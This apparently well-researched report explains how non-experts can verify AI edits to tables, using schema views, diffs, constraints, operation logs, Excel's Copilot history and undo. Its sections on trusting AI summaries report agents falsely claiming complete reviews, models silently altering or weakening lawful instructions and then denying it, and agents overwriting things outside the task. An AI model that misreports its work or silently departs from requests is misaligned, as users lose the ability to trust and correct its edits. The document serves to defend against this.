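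The students also seemed to struggle with the idea of a "join", which combines records from two tables through a field they share. About half of them ran out of time on that part, so the evidence is weak. The secretary will need a join, whatever her software calls it, to print the members' names on each household's letter. She may find it harder than the students did, since they had all taken two courses on information systems and about a third had used database software.

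The size of a data model also affects how well people can check it. Moody (2002), in *Complexity Effects on End User Understanding of Data Models*, found that end users understood and verified large data models significantly better when he divided them into chunks of manageable size. *An Empirical Investigation of End-User Query Development* found that when people used data models to retrieve information, a more detailed model improved their performance up to a certain size and worsened it beyond that. The club's two tables are well below any such limit, but a business that has let an AI add tables for two years may have passed it.

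*Performing and analyzing non-formal inspections of entity relationship diagram (ERD)*, a 2013 study of how people find defects in schema diagrams, found that missing information was harder to detect than other types of defect. Errors in how many records can be linked, and in whether a link is optional, were also hard to find. The dropped notes field, the most serious of the club's three errors, is missing information, so it is the kind of defect that readers of schemas tend to overlook.

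Sentences may suit the secretary better than a diagram. *The Assertions Approach*, an extract from a book on data modelling, recommends turning the whole schema into a list of plain-language statements that readers can check without special knowledge. If the designer names the relationships by a few simple rules, software can generate the statements automatically, so they don't have the gaps of an AI's summary. For the club, two of them might read "Each household must contain one or more members" and "Each member must belong to only one household". The second might remind the secretary of a student who spends half the year with each parent. The extract reports no experiment showing that people find more errors this way, but the secretary can check the statements against what she knows about the club.

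### Whether people look at it

In Jelly's user study, five of eight people relied mainly on the screens. With so few participants, the share of similar users who would find the schema view useful could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The conditions also favoured the schema view, because an experimenter had just explained each part of the interface and the participants knew they were supposed to evaluate the result. Someone who wants to send out letters before the weekend has less reason to open a side panel.

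Another experiment suggests that people concentrate on their task rather than the structure behind it. *Maru* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a user's preferences for organising information as rules the user can inspect and edit. These rules cover preferences such as which items belong together, which come first, and what rent counts as "affordable". Of the rules that the 12 participants created, 97% came from ordinary requests and actions such as sorting a list, and only 3% from deliberately editing the rules.

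The rules were still useful. Over a session, the share of generated screens that users approved fell from 74% to 61% with Maru, but from 71% to 33% with a system that didn't keep rules. So an explicit structure can help software produce better results even if hardly anyone edits it, but it helps with verification only if somebody reads it. The 97% is only indirect evidence about schema views, because Maru's rules concern the display rather than stored data, and because people can read a rule without editing it.

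A product could show the schema automatically, so that the user doesn't have to open it. After an edit that removes a field, for example, it could show the new list of fields before she goes back to the table. She would be more likely to see the list, but she would still have to notice that a field is missing.

### Which errors a schema can reveal

Most of the requests in Jelly's user study concerned the schema, but most errors may be in the data. When the secretary asks for a households table, the schema gains one table and one link, and the AI has to fill in that link for 500 members. It could assign any of them to the wrong household, and the schema would still be correct.

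The club's three errors would appear as follows in a view that lists only field names and in one that also shows types and links.

| Error | Field names only | Names, types and links |
|---|---|---|
| The notes field is gone | No entry for notes | No entry for notes |
| Postcodes are stored as numbers | "postcode" | "postcode: number" |
| Flat 3 and flat 7 share a household | "household" | "household: link to one household" |

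Someone who compares the new list of fields with the old one, which had only five entries, can easily see that the notes are missing. In Jelly, the secretary could click on an earlier message to see the old list again, but she would have to think of doing so. If she looks only at the new list, she may not notice the loss, because every entry in it is correct.

Whether the secretary can spot the postcode error depends on what the schema view shows. A list of field names looks correct, because it includes the expected "postcode" field. If the view also shows types, the error is visible, and correcting it in the schema would protect all future entries. But the secretary has to know that "number" is the wrong type for postcodes, even though they consist entirely of digits. The label "number (leading zeros will be lost)" would make the problem clear. A sample value would help much less, since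 only five of the 500 postcodes are damaged and a random sample would show a damaged one 1% of the time.

Neither view can show that a member is in the wrong household. The schema would look the same whether the AI had put every member in the right household or assigned all 500 at random. More detail about the structure doesn't help, because the structure is correct. A view of the AI's matching rule might help. Jelly's dependency graph can hold rules in ordinary language, but its schema view shows entities and attributes. Cao and colleagues describe a way for users to inspect the dependencies as future work.

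The secretary may have a high chance of spotting the error with the notes when she reads the schema, and the error with the postcodes if the view includes types. She cannot find the two strangers in one household this way. To find that error, she has to look at the records.

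## Comparing the data before and after

The secretary could read all 500 records to find the two strangers, but most of the records would be unchanged. If she kept a copy of the table from before the edit, software can compare it with the new one and list the differences. Programmers call this kind of data comparison a diff.

### How a table comparison works

The software first matches records and fields in the old table with those in the new one. For each matched record, it then compares the old and new values in every matched field and lists any that differ as altered. It lists unmatched records and fields as removed if they are only in the old table, and as added if they are only in the new one.

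Pairing records takes a key, which is a field or combination of fields that differs for every record. Membership numbers would work, but the club never assigned any. Software can instead pair rows by position, which works until somebody moves a row. If the AI returns the members sorted by city, almost every row is compared with a different person's, and nearly every name and phone number is listed as changed. Pairing by name still works after sorting, but it fails when two members share a name. It also fails when the AI corrects a misspelt name, because one member then seems to have left and another to have joined. Name and phone number together would probably be good enough for a club.

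Comparison software usually matches fields by name, so renaming "phone" to "mobile" can look like deleting 500 phone numbers and adding 500 others. Good software can also compare the contents. If the old and new fields contain the same 500 numbers, they are almost certainly the same field.

The comparison should cover the whole table, including the parts the user didn't ask about. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave an agent 45 desktop tasks, some in spreadsheets, with ordinary instructions. Each task included something the agent should have left alone, such as a file it could overwrite by taking a shortcut. The agent caused harm of this kind while completing 37.8% of the tasks. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because every task in the study contained a trap. But tests of spreadsheet agents can miss such damage. Chi and colleagues, for instance, score a workbook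 by comparing only the cell ranges that the task was supposed to change, so an agent could damage another sheet and still get full marks.

### When the structure changes too

The AI's edit keeps three of the club's old fields: name, phone and last payment. Comparing these fields for all 500 members gives 1,500 pairs of values, and every pair is identical. All of the AI's changes, right or wrong, therefore appear as removed or added cells. The members table has lost 500 addresses and 500 notes, and gained 1,500 parts of addresses and 500 household links. In total, a one-sentence request led the AI to remove or add 3,000 cells in this table and create a new table of 320 households.

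The number of differences is a poor guide to how much went wrong. If the AI had moved the addresses into the households table and left each member with only a link, 2,460 cells would differ (500 addresses and 500 notes removed, 500 links and 960 household cells added). The list of differences would be shorter, but this layout would permanently lose one of the two flat numbers.

The postcodes show the problem most clearly. The old table stored 01067 as part of an address, while the new table stores it as 1067 in a separate postcode field. Because the old table had no matching field, the comparison lists 1067 as one of 500 new postcodes instead of showing that 01067 became 1067. The missing notes are easier to find because they form a block of 500 removals, but that block is next to another 500 removals that the secretary expected.

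Software has to compare both formulas and their results, because either can change without the other. When someone inserts a row above a table, a spreadsheet changes a reference to cell B2 into a reference to B3, so that the formula still uses the same value. A comparison of the formulas alone would list a change although the result is the same. *Kale* (2026), which presents a prototype spreadsheet designed to avoid such problems, also describes the reverse case, in which a formula stays the same but gives a different result because the cell it refers to is now empty.

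### Making the list short enough to read

Nobody will read 3,000 entries, but most of them follow from a few rules, so the software can group them by rule. One line can cover the 2,000 cells involved in splitting the addresses, another the 500 notes, and a third the 500 links.

A line that summarizes many changes is reliable only if the software has tested every record it covers. To check the split addresses, the software can join each street, postcode and city again and compare the result with the old address, ignoring commas and spaces. The two match for 495 members. For the other five, the new table has "1067 Dresden" where the old one had "01067 Dresden". The secretary then reads one line and five exceptions instead of 2,000 cells. The software should show the exceptions first.

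The rejoined address is a helper column. Gordon and colleagues describe ColDeco, a 2023 prototype that also relies on helper columns, but uses them to show the intermediate steps of a calculation. Here, the helper column reverses a change so that the user can check whether the result matches the old data.

The same test distinguishes removals that lose data from harmless ones. The software can use the new table to rebuild all the addresses except those five, but none of the notes. It could therefore put "notes: removed, cannot be restored from the new table" at the top of the list. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* similarly suggests that code changes that delete a lot may deserve closer review.

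For the household links, the software could show the formula instead of the cells, as some spreadsheet users have asked. "Same street and house number" fits on one line, but the secretary may well find that rule sensible, as she might if the AI explained it in words. The software would help her more by listing the households whose members had different addresses in the old table. That list would include flat 3 and flat 7, along with harmless pairs such as "Hauptstr. 5" and "Hauptstraße 5". It can't be very long, because with 500 members in 320 households, at most 180 households can have more than one member, and most of those will have matching addresses.

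Deciding which differences are harmless requires knowledge of the data. To measure how much AI edits damage documents, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 types of document. Their recipe program, for example, treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal but penalises 800 g heavily. They also tried easier methods, but plain text comparison marked down changes that didn't affect the meaning, and GPT-5.4 tended to be too generous when asked to rate how well two versions matched. On the harder cases, where both versions were about the same length, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the scores from the purpose-built programs (1 would be perfect agreement). Asking a second AI whether the old and new tables match is therefore a weak substitute for a mechanical comparison.

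### How far to trust the AI's own summary

The AI can describe its edit in two sentences, which is shorter than any comparison. Gong and colleagues studied programming agents and found that only 1.7% of their descriptions clearly failed to match the changes. The rate was 3.5% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), the nearest equivalent to reorganising a table. The most common fault in refactoring descriptions was leaving out significant changes (40.5% of the faulty ones), as happened with the club's notes.

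The scoring couldn't detect subtle errors, such as a single false detail in a description, because it checked only whether the description was long enough for the size of the change, mentioned types of file that had changed, and used wording that suited the type of task.

Summaries are much less reliable about how thorough the AI has been. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. They then checked the reports against records of which files each agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Even so, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Of all runs,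 55% ended with a misleading report.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% to 96% across models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These agents were reading files, not editing tables, and the researchers had chosen long tasks in which skipping something was tempting. But the secretary's AI might make the same kind of claim, such as "I checked every household against the original addresses". She has more reason to doubt that than "I split the addresses into three fields", which she can confirm by looking. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a recheck of ten repairs that AI agents had reported as finished. Of the claims about code, 40% were false, although ten cases are far too few to establish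 a general rate.

An AI may also depart from a request without saying so. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models together. The gap was widest in fields such as law and healthcare, where a model may treat a request as unwise. A model has less reason to do that when it is splitting addresses. AlShikh also challenged 65 of the Claude models' departures over four turns of conversation. The model admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of them, while in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. Asking the AI afterwards therefore often reveals a change, but a denial is weak evidence that it made none.

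Software can generate the summary of changes from the before-and-after comparison instead of having the AI write it. The summary would then include "Notes removed from 500 records" even if the AI would have left it out.

### DELEGATE-52: how much damage there is to find

Laban and colleagues' DELEGATE-52 test measures how much of a document survives a long series of AI edits. It contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, recipes and crystallography. Each set comes with five to ten pairs of instructions, in which the second instruction reverses the first. The model carries out each instruction in a fresh session, with some irrelevant documents alongside. After each pair, software compares the result with the original.

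The researchers tested 19 models: twelve from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic and Google, and one each from Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. The table shows the average percentage of content that seven of them preserved. The last column gives the share of runs with at least one large failure, meaning a loss of ten points or more in a single pair of edits.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
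|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 60.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Large failures account for 81% to 97% of the damage, depending on the model, although the averages suggest a slow, steady loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the runs had no large failure in 20 edits, and a first one occurred in about one in twenty pairs of edits. A user can easily see several clean edits in a row, conclude that the AI is reliable and stop comparing the data shortly before the AI loses a tenth of the table.

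The type of damage also depends on the model. Missing content made up over 70% of the loss in the weakest models, but between 22% and 27% in the two Claude models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Counting the records before and after an edit therefore catches most of the damage from a weak model but much less of the damage from a strong one, so comparing the values themselves is more important with better models.

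Tables are among the easier material for models, but the results are mixed. Models did comparatively well on database schemas and on documents with a repetitive structure. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models preserved at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in 11 fields. After a single pair of edits, GPT-5.2 preserved an average of 95.6% in code and configuration files, which include spreadsheets, and 91.5% in structured records, which include accounting ledgers. Its only lower category average was 89.9%, for everyday documents. Splitting, merging and classifying were slightly harder than other operations, and the secretary's request involves all three.

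Document size made a bigger difference. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but only 59.9% of documents of 10,000 tokens. A club's table of 500 members, at perhaps 30 tokens each, has about 15,000 tokens. If the AI rewrites the table itself instead of running a program on it, it is working with more text than the largest documents in the test. The researchers also tested four models with tools. The models lost an average of six points more with tools than without them, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

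A high score shows that the content survived, but not that the AI carried out the first instruction well, since a half-finished change is easier to reverse. A low score doesn't show which of the two edits did the harm. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the researchers published after the paper attracted attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%. It adds that the tools were simple, and that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised software. That is plausible, but the notes give no figures for any such product.

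The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, so the results don't cover Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2, which would probably do better. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, a version only 16 months newer. Other tests suggest that spreadsheet work is still hard for AI, though they measure something else. The best model in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of complete business tasks in spreadsheets, got 34.89%. On GDP.xlsx, which tests whether models can answer professional questions from a workbook, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3%, according to the page for *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's benchmark for AI tax agents. How well a model answers such questions doesn't show whether it would damage the file.

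### Reading a sample of rows

Without a comparison, the natural thing to do is to look at some of the rows. Suppose the secretary picks 20 of the 500 at random and recognises a damaged postcode whenever she sees one. She misses the problem only if all five damaged rows are among the 480 she doesn't read. Her chance of finding at least one is

**1 − (480/500 × 479/499 × 478/498 × 477/497 × 476/496) ≈ 18.5%**

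To raise it to 95%, she would have to read 225 rows, almost half the table. A clean sample of 20 rows also doesn't rule out extensive damage, because if 68 rows in the table were damaged, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none of them.

The false household is even harder to find this way, and her chance of finding it depends more on how the software displays the links than on how carefully she reads. If each row shows only a household number, she has to draw both strangers to notice that their numbers match, which has a chance of 20/500 × 19/499, or about 0.15%. If each row also listed the other people in the household, drawing either stranger would be enough, and the chance would rise to 7.8%.

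A spreadsheet can quickly test a rule such as "every postcode has five characters" on all 500 rows and find all five damaged ones. The secretary only has to think of the rule, and checking a sample can help. If she finds one damaged row, she knows what sort of error to look for and can use a rule to find the others.

### Rules as automatic checks

The postcode rule is a constraint, and she can run it after the edit to get a list of records to correct. She can also store it in the database before the edit. The database then rejects the value 1067 and returns an error message, so the AI has a chance to fix the mistake before she sees it.

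The second use depends on the rule being in the schema. When Kalumin and Deshpande left their six rules out of both the schema and the prompt, neither model added any checks.

Listing the rules in the prompt helped less than one might expect. The researchers read the resulting commands without running them, and only 15 of the 60 would have raised an error when a change broke a rule. Most of the others would have made no change and raised no error. At the club, the AI could then report that it had added a new member when the table had not changed. The commands also became longer and harder to review. For a rule about unique ID numbers, their average length rose from 16 words to 153.

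Kalumin and Deshpande point out that most databases can't enforce rules that require counting or comparing several records, such as "every household has at least one member." The exceptions are rules about unique values and links. Software would have to test a rule like the household one separately after each edit.

The secretary is unlikely to write many rules herself. Kalumin and Deshpande propose a component that would derive candidate rules from existing data, among other sources, and test each one on new changes before enforcing it. They have built the part that enforces certain rules but not the part that discovers them. Discovered rules may also be coincidences. If all 500 members live in Germany, software could infer that every postcode has five digits, and the database would then reject a new member's four-digit Austrian postcode.

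Rules about values don't protect a field from removal. For example, a rule that every note must be under 200 characters has nothing to test once the notes are gone, and PostgreSQL deletes such a rule along with the column. Comparing the new table with the old one is a better safeguard against removal.

Some errors pass both the rule checks and the comparison of the old and new tables. For example, two lodgers may share a flat but want separate letters. Their addresses were identical in the old table, so putting them in one household breaks no rule and produces no exception. Or a member may have moved last spring without anyone updating the record, so both tables have the same wrong address. The data doesn't contradict either mistake, so finding them takes someone who knows the people.

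## Traceable history: recording what changed, when and by whom

A data comparison can't show the order of the changes or what the secretary had asked for. If she corrected a phone number an hour after the AI reorganised the table, her correction would appear among the AI's changes. To separate the two, she needs a traceable history, which is a record of successive changes that she can read and use to go back to earlier states.

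### Saved states, operation logs and provenance

The simplest history is a series of saved states, which are dated copies of the whole table. They show what the table looked like on a given day, such as last Monday. The secretary can make them without special software by copying the file before each AI edit, and a copy of 500 records takes up less space than a photo. Saved states also work however the AI makes its changes, even if it returns a whole new file.

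Saved copies of data don't record what happened between them. In *Baseline*, Edwards and Petricek give the example of a person who moves a field and then renames it. The new schema looks the same as if she had deleted the field and inserted another, but the data survives only in the first case. Software can try to guess which happened. In *Meaningful Change Detection in Structured Data*, Chawathe and Garcia-Molina compare two saved copies and look for whole blocks of data that have moved, as well as single insertions and deletions, but the result is still an inference.

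An operation log records changes in the order they happen, each as an instruction such as "rename phone to mobile". Software can rebuild any earlier version of the table by starting with an empty one and repeating the instructions up to that point. Most of the work falls on the software's developers, who have to define every operation and send every edit through the log. If an AI runs a script that replaces the file, the log may contain only "file replaced". The log also has to include what the AI wrote, because a model may group the members differently if it receives the same request again. A complete log also keeps data that the owner wanted to delete, such as the address of someone who has left the club.

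Provenance records where a single value came from. For the postcode 1067, it might be "written by the AI on Tuesday, from the address ending in 01067 Dresden, when the secretary asked for separate address fields". The AI's edit put 2,000 new values into the members table, so it would be less wasteful to store these details in a shared entry and give each value a short reference to it. But once a value is gone, its provenance has nothing to attach to. The secretary can't click on a deleted note, so the club's worst loss would go unrecorded. Provenance also doesn't show whether a value is correct, since the wrong household link would have provenance as complete as that of any correct link.

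### How TractorBeam's log works

*TractorBeam* (Gururaja, Martelaro and Strubell, 2026) describes a browser extension for people who read many PDF documents. The user defines a set of "highlighters", each for one kind of passage, such as descriptions of methods. Each highlighter has a name, an optional description and a list of examples. When the user clicks a button, a language model marks the passages that fit each one. The set of highlighters is a schema, because it determines which kinds of thing the user records.

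When the user changes this schema, for example by adding a highlighter or another example, or by editing a description, TractorBeam logs the change as an event instead of overwriting the old version. It can replay these events to produce the schema as it stood at any point. The user can read the list of events, bookmark a version and return to an earlier one.

TractorBeam also saves every run of the AI, together with the model's settings and a reference to the version of the schema used to write the model's instructions. It gives each run a short name and adds a bookmark with that name to the schema's history. If a user gets good highlights on Monday but worse ones after rewriting a description on Tuesday, she can look up the description behind Monday's run and go back to it. She can also redisplay the highlights from any old run, although Gururaja and colleagues leave a direct comparison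 of two runs to future work.

If the club's software kept a similar log, and the AI worked through named operations, it might look like this:

| Entry | Made by | Change | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secretary | Corrected one phone number | None |
| 2 | AI, run "calmly sort" | Split address into street, city and postcode | Split the addresses and put households in their own table |
| 3 | AI, run "calmly sort" | Changed postcode from text to number | Same |
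| 4 | AI, run "calmly sort" | Created households and linked 500 members | Same |
| 5 | AI, run "calmly sort" | Removed notes | Same |

The secretary could see in a few seconds that entries 3 and 5 were not part of the request. The log shows the change to the postcodes on its own line, whereas in a data comparison it is hidden among 500 new values. But if the AI had created the postcode field as a number from the start, the log would have no separate line for the change of type. In either case, the false household stays hidden in entry 4.

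TractorBeam's log is not enough for a table, because it records changes to the structure but leaves the user to fit the old data into the new structure. The extension has no operation for splitting or merging highlighters, so a user who wants to split one has to create a new highlighter and reassign the examples herself. One participant who used it for two weeks found the thought of redoing the categories "daunting".

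### Following a value through a structural change

When the AI splits an address, the postcode moves into a field of its own. The history can link it to its earlier place in the full address only if the software can tell that it is the same postcode. Otherwise, the postcode seems to have been created on the day of the split.

Edwards and Petricek built their prototype, Baseline, to keep such connections, using a technique they call operational differencing. Every field and record has a permanent identifier, so renaming or moving a field doesn't change its identity. Baseline stores each edit as an operation on an identified place and treats schema changes the same way as changes to values. A set of rules determines how to adjust an operation when another has happened first.

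Edwards and Petricek's simplest example is a field that contains the number 0. One operation replaces the 0 with 2. Another turns the field into a list, so that 0 becomes [0]. If the field is already a list, the replacement has to apply to its first item instead of the whole field, so that the result is [2] whichever operation comes first. They call this *projection*, which means carrying an edit forward past another change. *Retraction* carries an edit back to the form it would have had before the change, and it sometimes fails. For instance, adding a second item to the list can't be carried back, because the field held only a single value before the change.

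Baseline moves an edit from one copy of the data to another by retracting it to a state that both copies share, then projecting it through the changes in the other copy. Suppose two people have copies of the same to-do list. One reassigns a task from Jack to Jill. The other changes the list to allow several people per task and adds Tom ahead of Jack. After Baseline transfers the reassignment, the second copy lists Tom and Jill. Software that compares only saved states would report a conflict here, and a person would have to resolve it.

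The club's treasurer might correct a postcode in an old copy of the table, where the whole address is in one field. The software would then need to put his correction into the new postcode field. Edwards and colleagues set a similar challenge for designers of such systems, in which one person splits lines of text into columns for names and email addresses while another keeps editing the original list. Baseline has a working solution for comma-separated text.

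The same technique can help a reader find where a value came from. Baseline shows two versions of a database, one above the other, with the differences in green. When the user selects a cell in one version, Baseline outlines the matching cell in the other, even if it is in a different table. It finds the match by transferring an operation that does nothing and noting where it ends up. If this worked for the club's addresses, the secretary could select 1067 and see the old address, which contains 01067, outlined above.

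Edwards and Petricek found it harder to show what had stayed the same than to show what had changed. They first tried the usual side-by-side and interleaved text comparisons, but these worked poorly for complicated structural changes.

### One operation instead of 2,000 cells

An operation log can record the change to the club's addresses in one line, "split address into street, city and postcode". That line is shorter than a list of changed cells, and it also shows that every new value came from the old address, which the list does not. Comparison software has to infer this, but the log includes it because it records the operation that made the change.

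Baseline would need several lines for this. Its *Match* operation copies one piece of text at a time into another column, and the user has to describe the piece with a regular expression, a compact code for text patterns. Edwards and Petricek are dissatisfied with this solution because they want users to be able to perform every operation directly on the screen. The secretary would need a plain-language label for the whole group of operations.

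The households show more clearly what a log can add. To move customers out of a table of orders, Baseline's *Split* operation first creates one customer for each order. The user then merges the duplicates, one operation at a time. For the club, this would create 500 households and take 180 merges to reduce them to 320. One merge wrongly combines flat 3 with flat 7. If each line of the log shows both addresses, the secretary can find the error by reading 180 lines instead of 500 links. She could not find it in a log that contained only "created households", so some operations are more useful logged in full than in summary.

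The prototype also has a weakness in handling merged records. Suppose two orders list the same customer, and Baseline has merged the two customer records in the new version. If someone then changes the address on one order in the old version and transfers the change, Baseline may drop it. Edwards and Petricek think Baseline should separate the records again. In the club's case, a couple might share a household until one of them moves out. If the treasurer enters the new address in his old copy, it may never reach the secretary's table.

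A log can also contain too much, since an AI may add a field, fill it, delete it and start again in response to one request. Baseline removes operations that cancel each other out before it displays the differences, so the reader sees only the net effect. *Denicek* (Petricek and Edwards, 2025) applies the idea of recorded edits more widely, representing whole programs as series of edits to a document.

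None of this is close to a finished product. Edwards and Petricek describe their operations and rules as "worryingly complex and still incomplete", and their only feedback is informal, from people who tried a guided demonstration. They point out that existing version control systems, which programmers use to track changes, all work by comparing saved states. This works with files from any program, whereas an operation log requires every program that edits the data to record its operations.

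### Telling the AI's edits from a person's

TractorBeam marks the user's own passages with plain underlines and the AI's with wavy highlights, which are heavier because users already know what they marked themselves. The AI's highlights are provisional until the user accepts or rejects them as examples, after which they have the same status as the user's own annotations.

This last step could mislead people when several of them rely on the same table. Suppose the secretary accepts 500 household links with one click and the history lists them under her name. The treasurer might later assume she had entered each one from her own knowledge. A better entry would name the AI as the writer and the secretary as the person who accepted the links.

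A reader also needs to see the request that led to the change. If the entry reads only "Notes removed by AI", the treasurer knows what made the change but may suppose that the secretary wanted it. If it also includes her request to split the addresses and group the households, he can see that she never mentioned the notes. TractorBeam connects requests to changes by linking each run to the version of the schema behind its instructions, and Jelly similarly saves a version with every chat message.

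### What Excel added in 2026

Microsoft spent much of 2026 making edits by its AI assistant, Copilot, easier to trace in Excel. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) announced coloured highlights on the cells that Copilot changes and a green mark on the tab of each changed sheet. These disappear when the user finishes that turn with Copilot, so they help a user who checks immediately but leave no lasting record.

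Excel's Show Changes panel lists past edits on cards. According to Microsoft's *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026), these cards in Excel for the web now carry a small flag and a Copilot icon when a collaborator has used Copilot to make the change.

Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Microsoft's monthly announcements, describes the next two additions, both of which concern reading the list. In August, Copilot gained a "change history skill" that lets it summarise recent edits and explain how people and AI have modified a workbook. In November, Show Changes began to group Copilot's edits into summary cards, at first only for people who test early versions of Excel on Windows. These cards would help the secretary if they described what was done, as in "Split address into three fields", but not if they only gave a count, such as "2,000 cells changed".

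Excel's history also has gaps. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* gives a limit of 365 days and warns that some edits may be missing, such as those made in an unsupported version of Excel. If the secretary consults her notes only when she plans the annual dinner, the record of their removal could have expired before she notices they are gone. To recover an older version of the workbook, users need a separate feature, Version History, which provides saved states.

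The announcements of the Copilot mark and the grouped cards don't mention any link to the user's request. Copilot has offered a history of past conversations since August, but that history is in a different pane and requires a commercial licence. A treasurer who found the Copilot icon next to the removed notes would probably have to ask the secretary what she had typed into Copilot.

Windows Latest's *Microsoft Excel Copilot Canvas feature* (2026) welcomed the August skill because users no longer have to read the history and work out what changed. That is convenient for someone catching up with colleagues, but someone checking an AI's edits would be relying on a summary written by the same AI or another one, and such summaries often leave things out. Copilot's answer does draw on recorded changes, though, and Microsoft explains how to open the list of them. The secretary could ask Copilot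 where to look and then read the entries herself.

Edwards and Petricek describe two database tools for programmers that concentrate on the schema instead. EdgeDB compares the old and new schema and, where the difference is ambiguous, prompts the developer for the intended operations. This settles whether a field was renamed or replaced, but it works only if the person answering made the change, so the secretary couldn't answer for a change the AI made. EvolveDB lets developers edit a model of the database's structure, records those edits as operations, and uses the record to generate the commands that update the database. A tool like that would record "remove notes" in the history before anything happened to the notes.

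### Whether people read histories

When Gururaja and colleagues tested TractorBeam with 13 people in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the participants did not use the versioning features. They improved their highlighters step by step without going back to earlier versions. The researchers suspect that the tool was too complex for a first session. The sessions may also have been too short to produce versions worth returning to.

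Structural changes may also be hard to find in a plain chronological list. TractorBeam recorded 564 events for the three people who completed a two-week trial, but they renamed a highlighter or rewrote its description only 16 times. Those few changes would be mixed in with hundreds of added examples and highlights. A history that can show structural changes alone would be much quicker to check.

Many spreadsheet users already keep a history by saving copies. Edwards and colleagues quote other researchers' story of Frieda, a fictional office manager based on their observations of real workplaces. Each year she adapts her company's new budget spreadsheet to her department. She compares last year's official version with her own to remind herself what she changed, and she saves copies as she works so she can recover if an idea turns out badly. The changes she reviews, however, are her own. Jelly's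 users also valued the chat history as a way to return to an earlier state.

More elaborate histories may put people off. Git, the version control system most programmers use, can compare and combine versions in great detail, but Edwards and colleagues observe that it baffles many developers as well as end users. Baseline's design is closer to Frieda's habit. A user starts a new version by copying the document, and each document carries its own history. The software can then compare any two copies, wherever they are stored.

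The evidence on how ordinary users read histories is limited. Frieda is a composite character, and the TractorBeam sessions were short. Neither source measured whether people with a history find more errors in an AI's edits than people without one. Both are consistent with people consulting a history mainly when they already know something is wrong.

A history can still help with checking at that point. Suppose the post office returns a letter because of the postcode 1067. If the secretary can select that value and go straight to the entry where the AI changed the field's type, she can see at once what went wrong. In a list sorted by date, she would first have to guess when the change happened.

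## Undo: what can be reversed and what cannot

A history can show the secretary that the AI removed her notes, but she still has to get them back. Most programs have an "undo" command, though what it does varies widely. *Reflections on Undo*, a paper on how interactive programs implement the command, concludes that "there is no common understanding or definition of undo".

### Stepwise undo, restoring a version and selective undo

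Stepwise undo reverses changes one at a time, starting with the latest. Many early editors could go back only one step. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, describe two ways to go back further. In linear undo, a pointer moves back and forth along the list of changes, but new work after an undo can make it impossible to return to some earlier states. In history undo, which the text editor Emacs uses, the program adds each reversal to the end of the list as a new change. The user can then undo an undo and return to any earlier state.

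Restoring an earlier version replaces the whole table with a saved state.

Selective undo reverses one past change and keeps the changes made after it. As Berlage points out in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, stepwise undo can't do this because it must also reverse every later change. Prakash and Knister wanted selective undo for documents that several people edit at once, where someone who presses "undo" expects to reverse her own last change, not a colleague's. A secretary who wants to reverse the AI's changes but keep the treasurer's is in a similar position.

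Software can't always reverse an old change by carrying out its opposite. In one of Prakash and Knister's examples, one person inserts an x as the fourth character of a text, and another then inserts a y at the start. The x is now the fifth character, so deleting the fourth would remove the wrong letter. Permanent identifiers for records and fields avoid this problem, but they don't help when one change builds on another. In another example, a circle has a radius of 6. One operation doubles it to 12, and the next sets it to 4. If the software undoes the first operation by halving the current radius, the circle ends up with a radius of 2, which it never had. Prakash and Knister therefore designed their system to detect such dependencies and to refuse to undo a change until the user has reversed the later changes that depend on it.

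### The club's 12 payments

Suppose nobody notices the AI's errors for a week. The club now has a households table, so the treasurer starts recording membership fees there, one payment per household. He has entered 12 payments by the time the secretary notices that her notes are missing.

Stepwise undo would have to remove his 12 payments before it reached the AI's changes. Restoring last week's version would bring back the notes, the zeros and the old addresses, but it would delete the households table and the payments in it. The secretary could copy the current table first and re-enter the payments afterwards, which might take ten minutes for 12 payments but would be impractical for 1,200.

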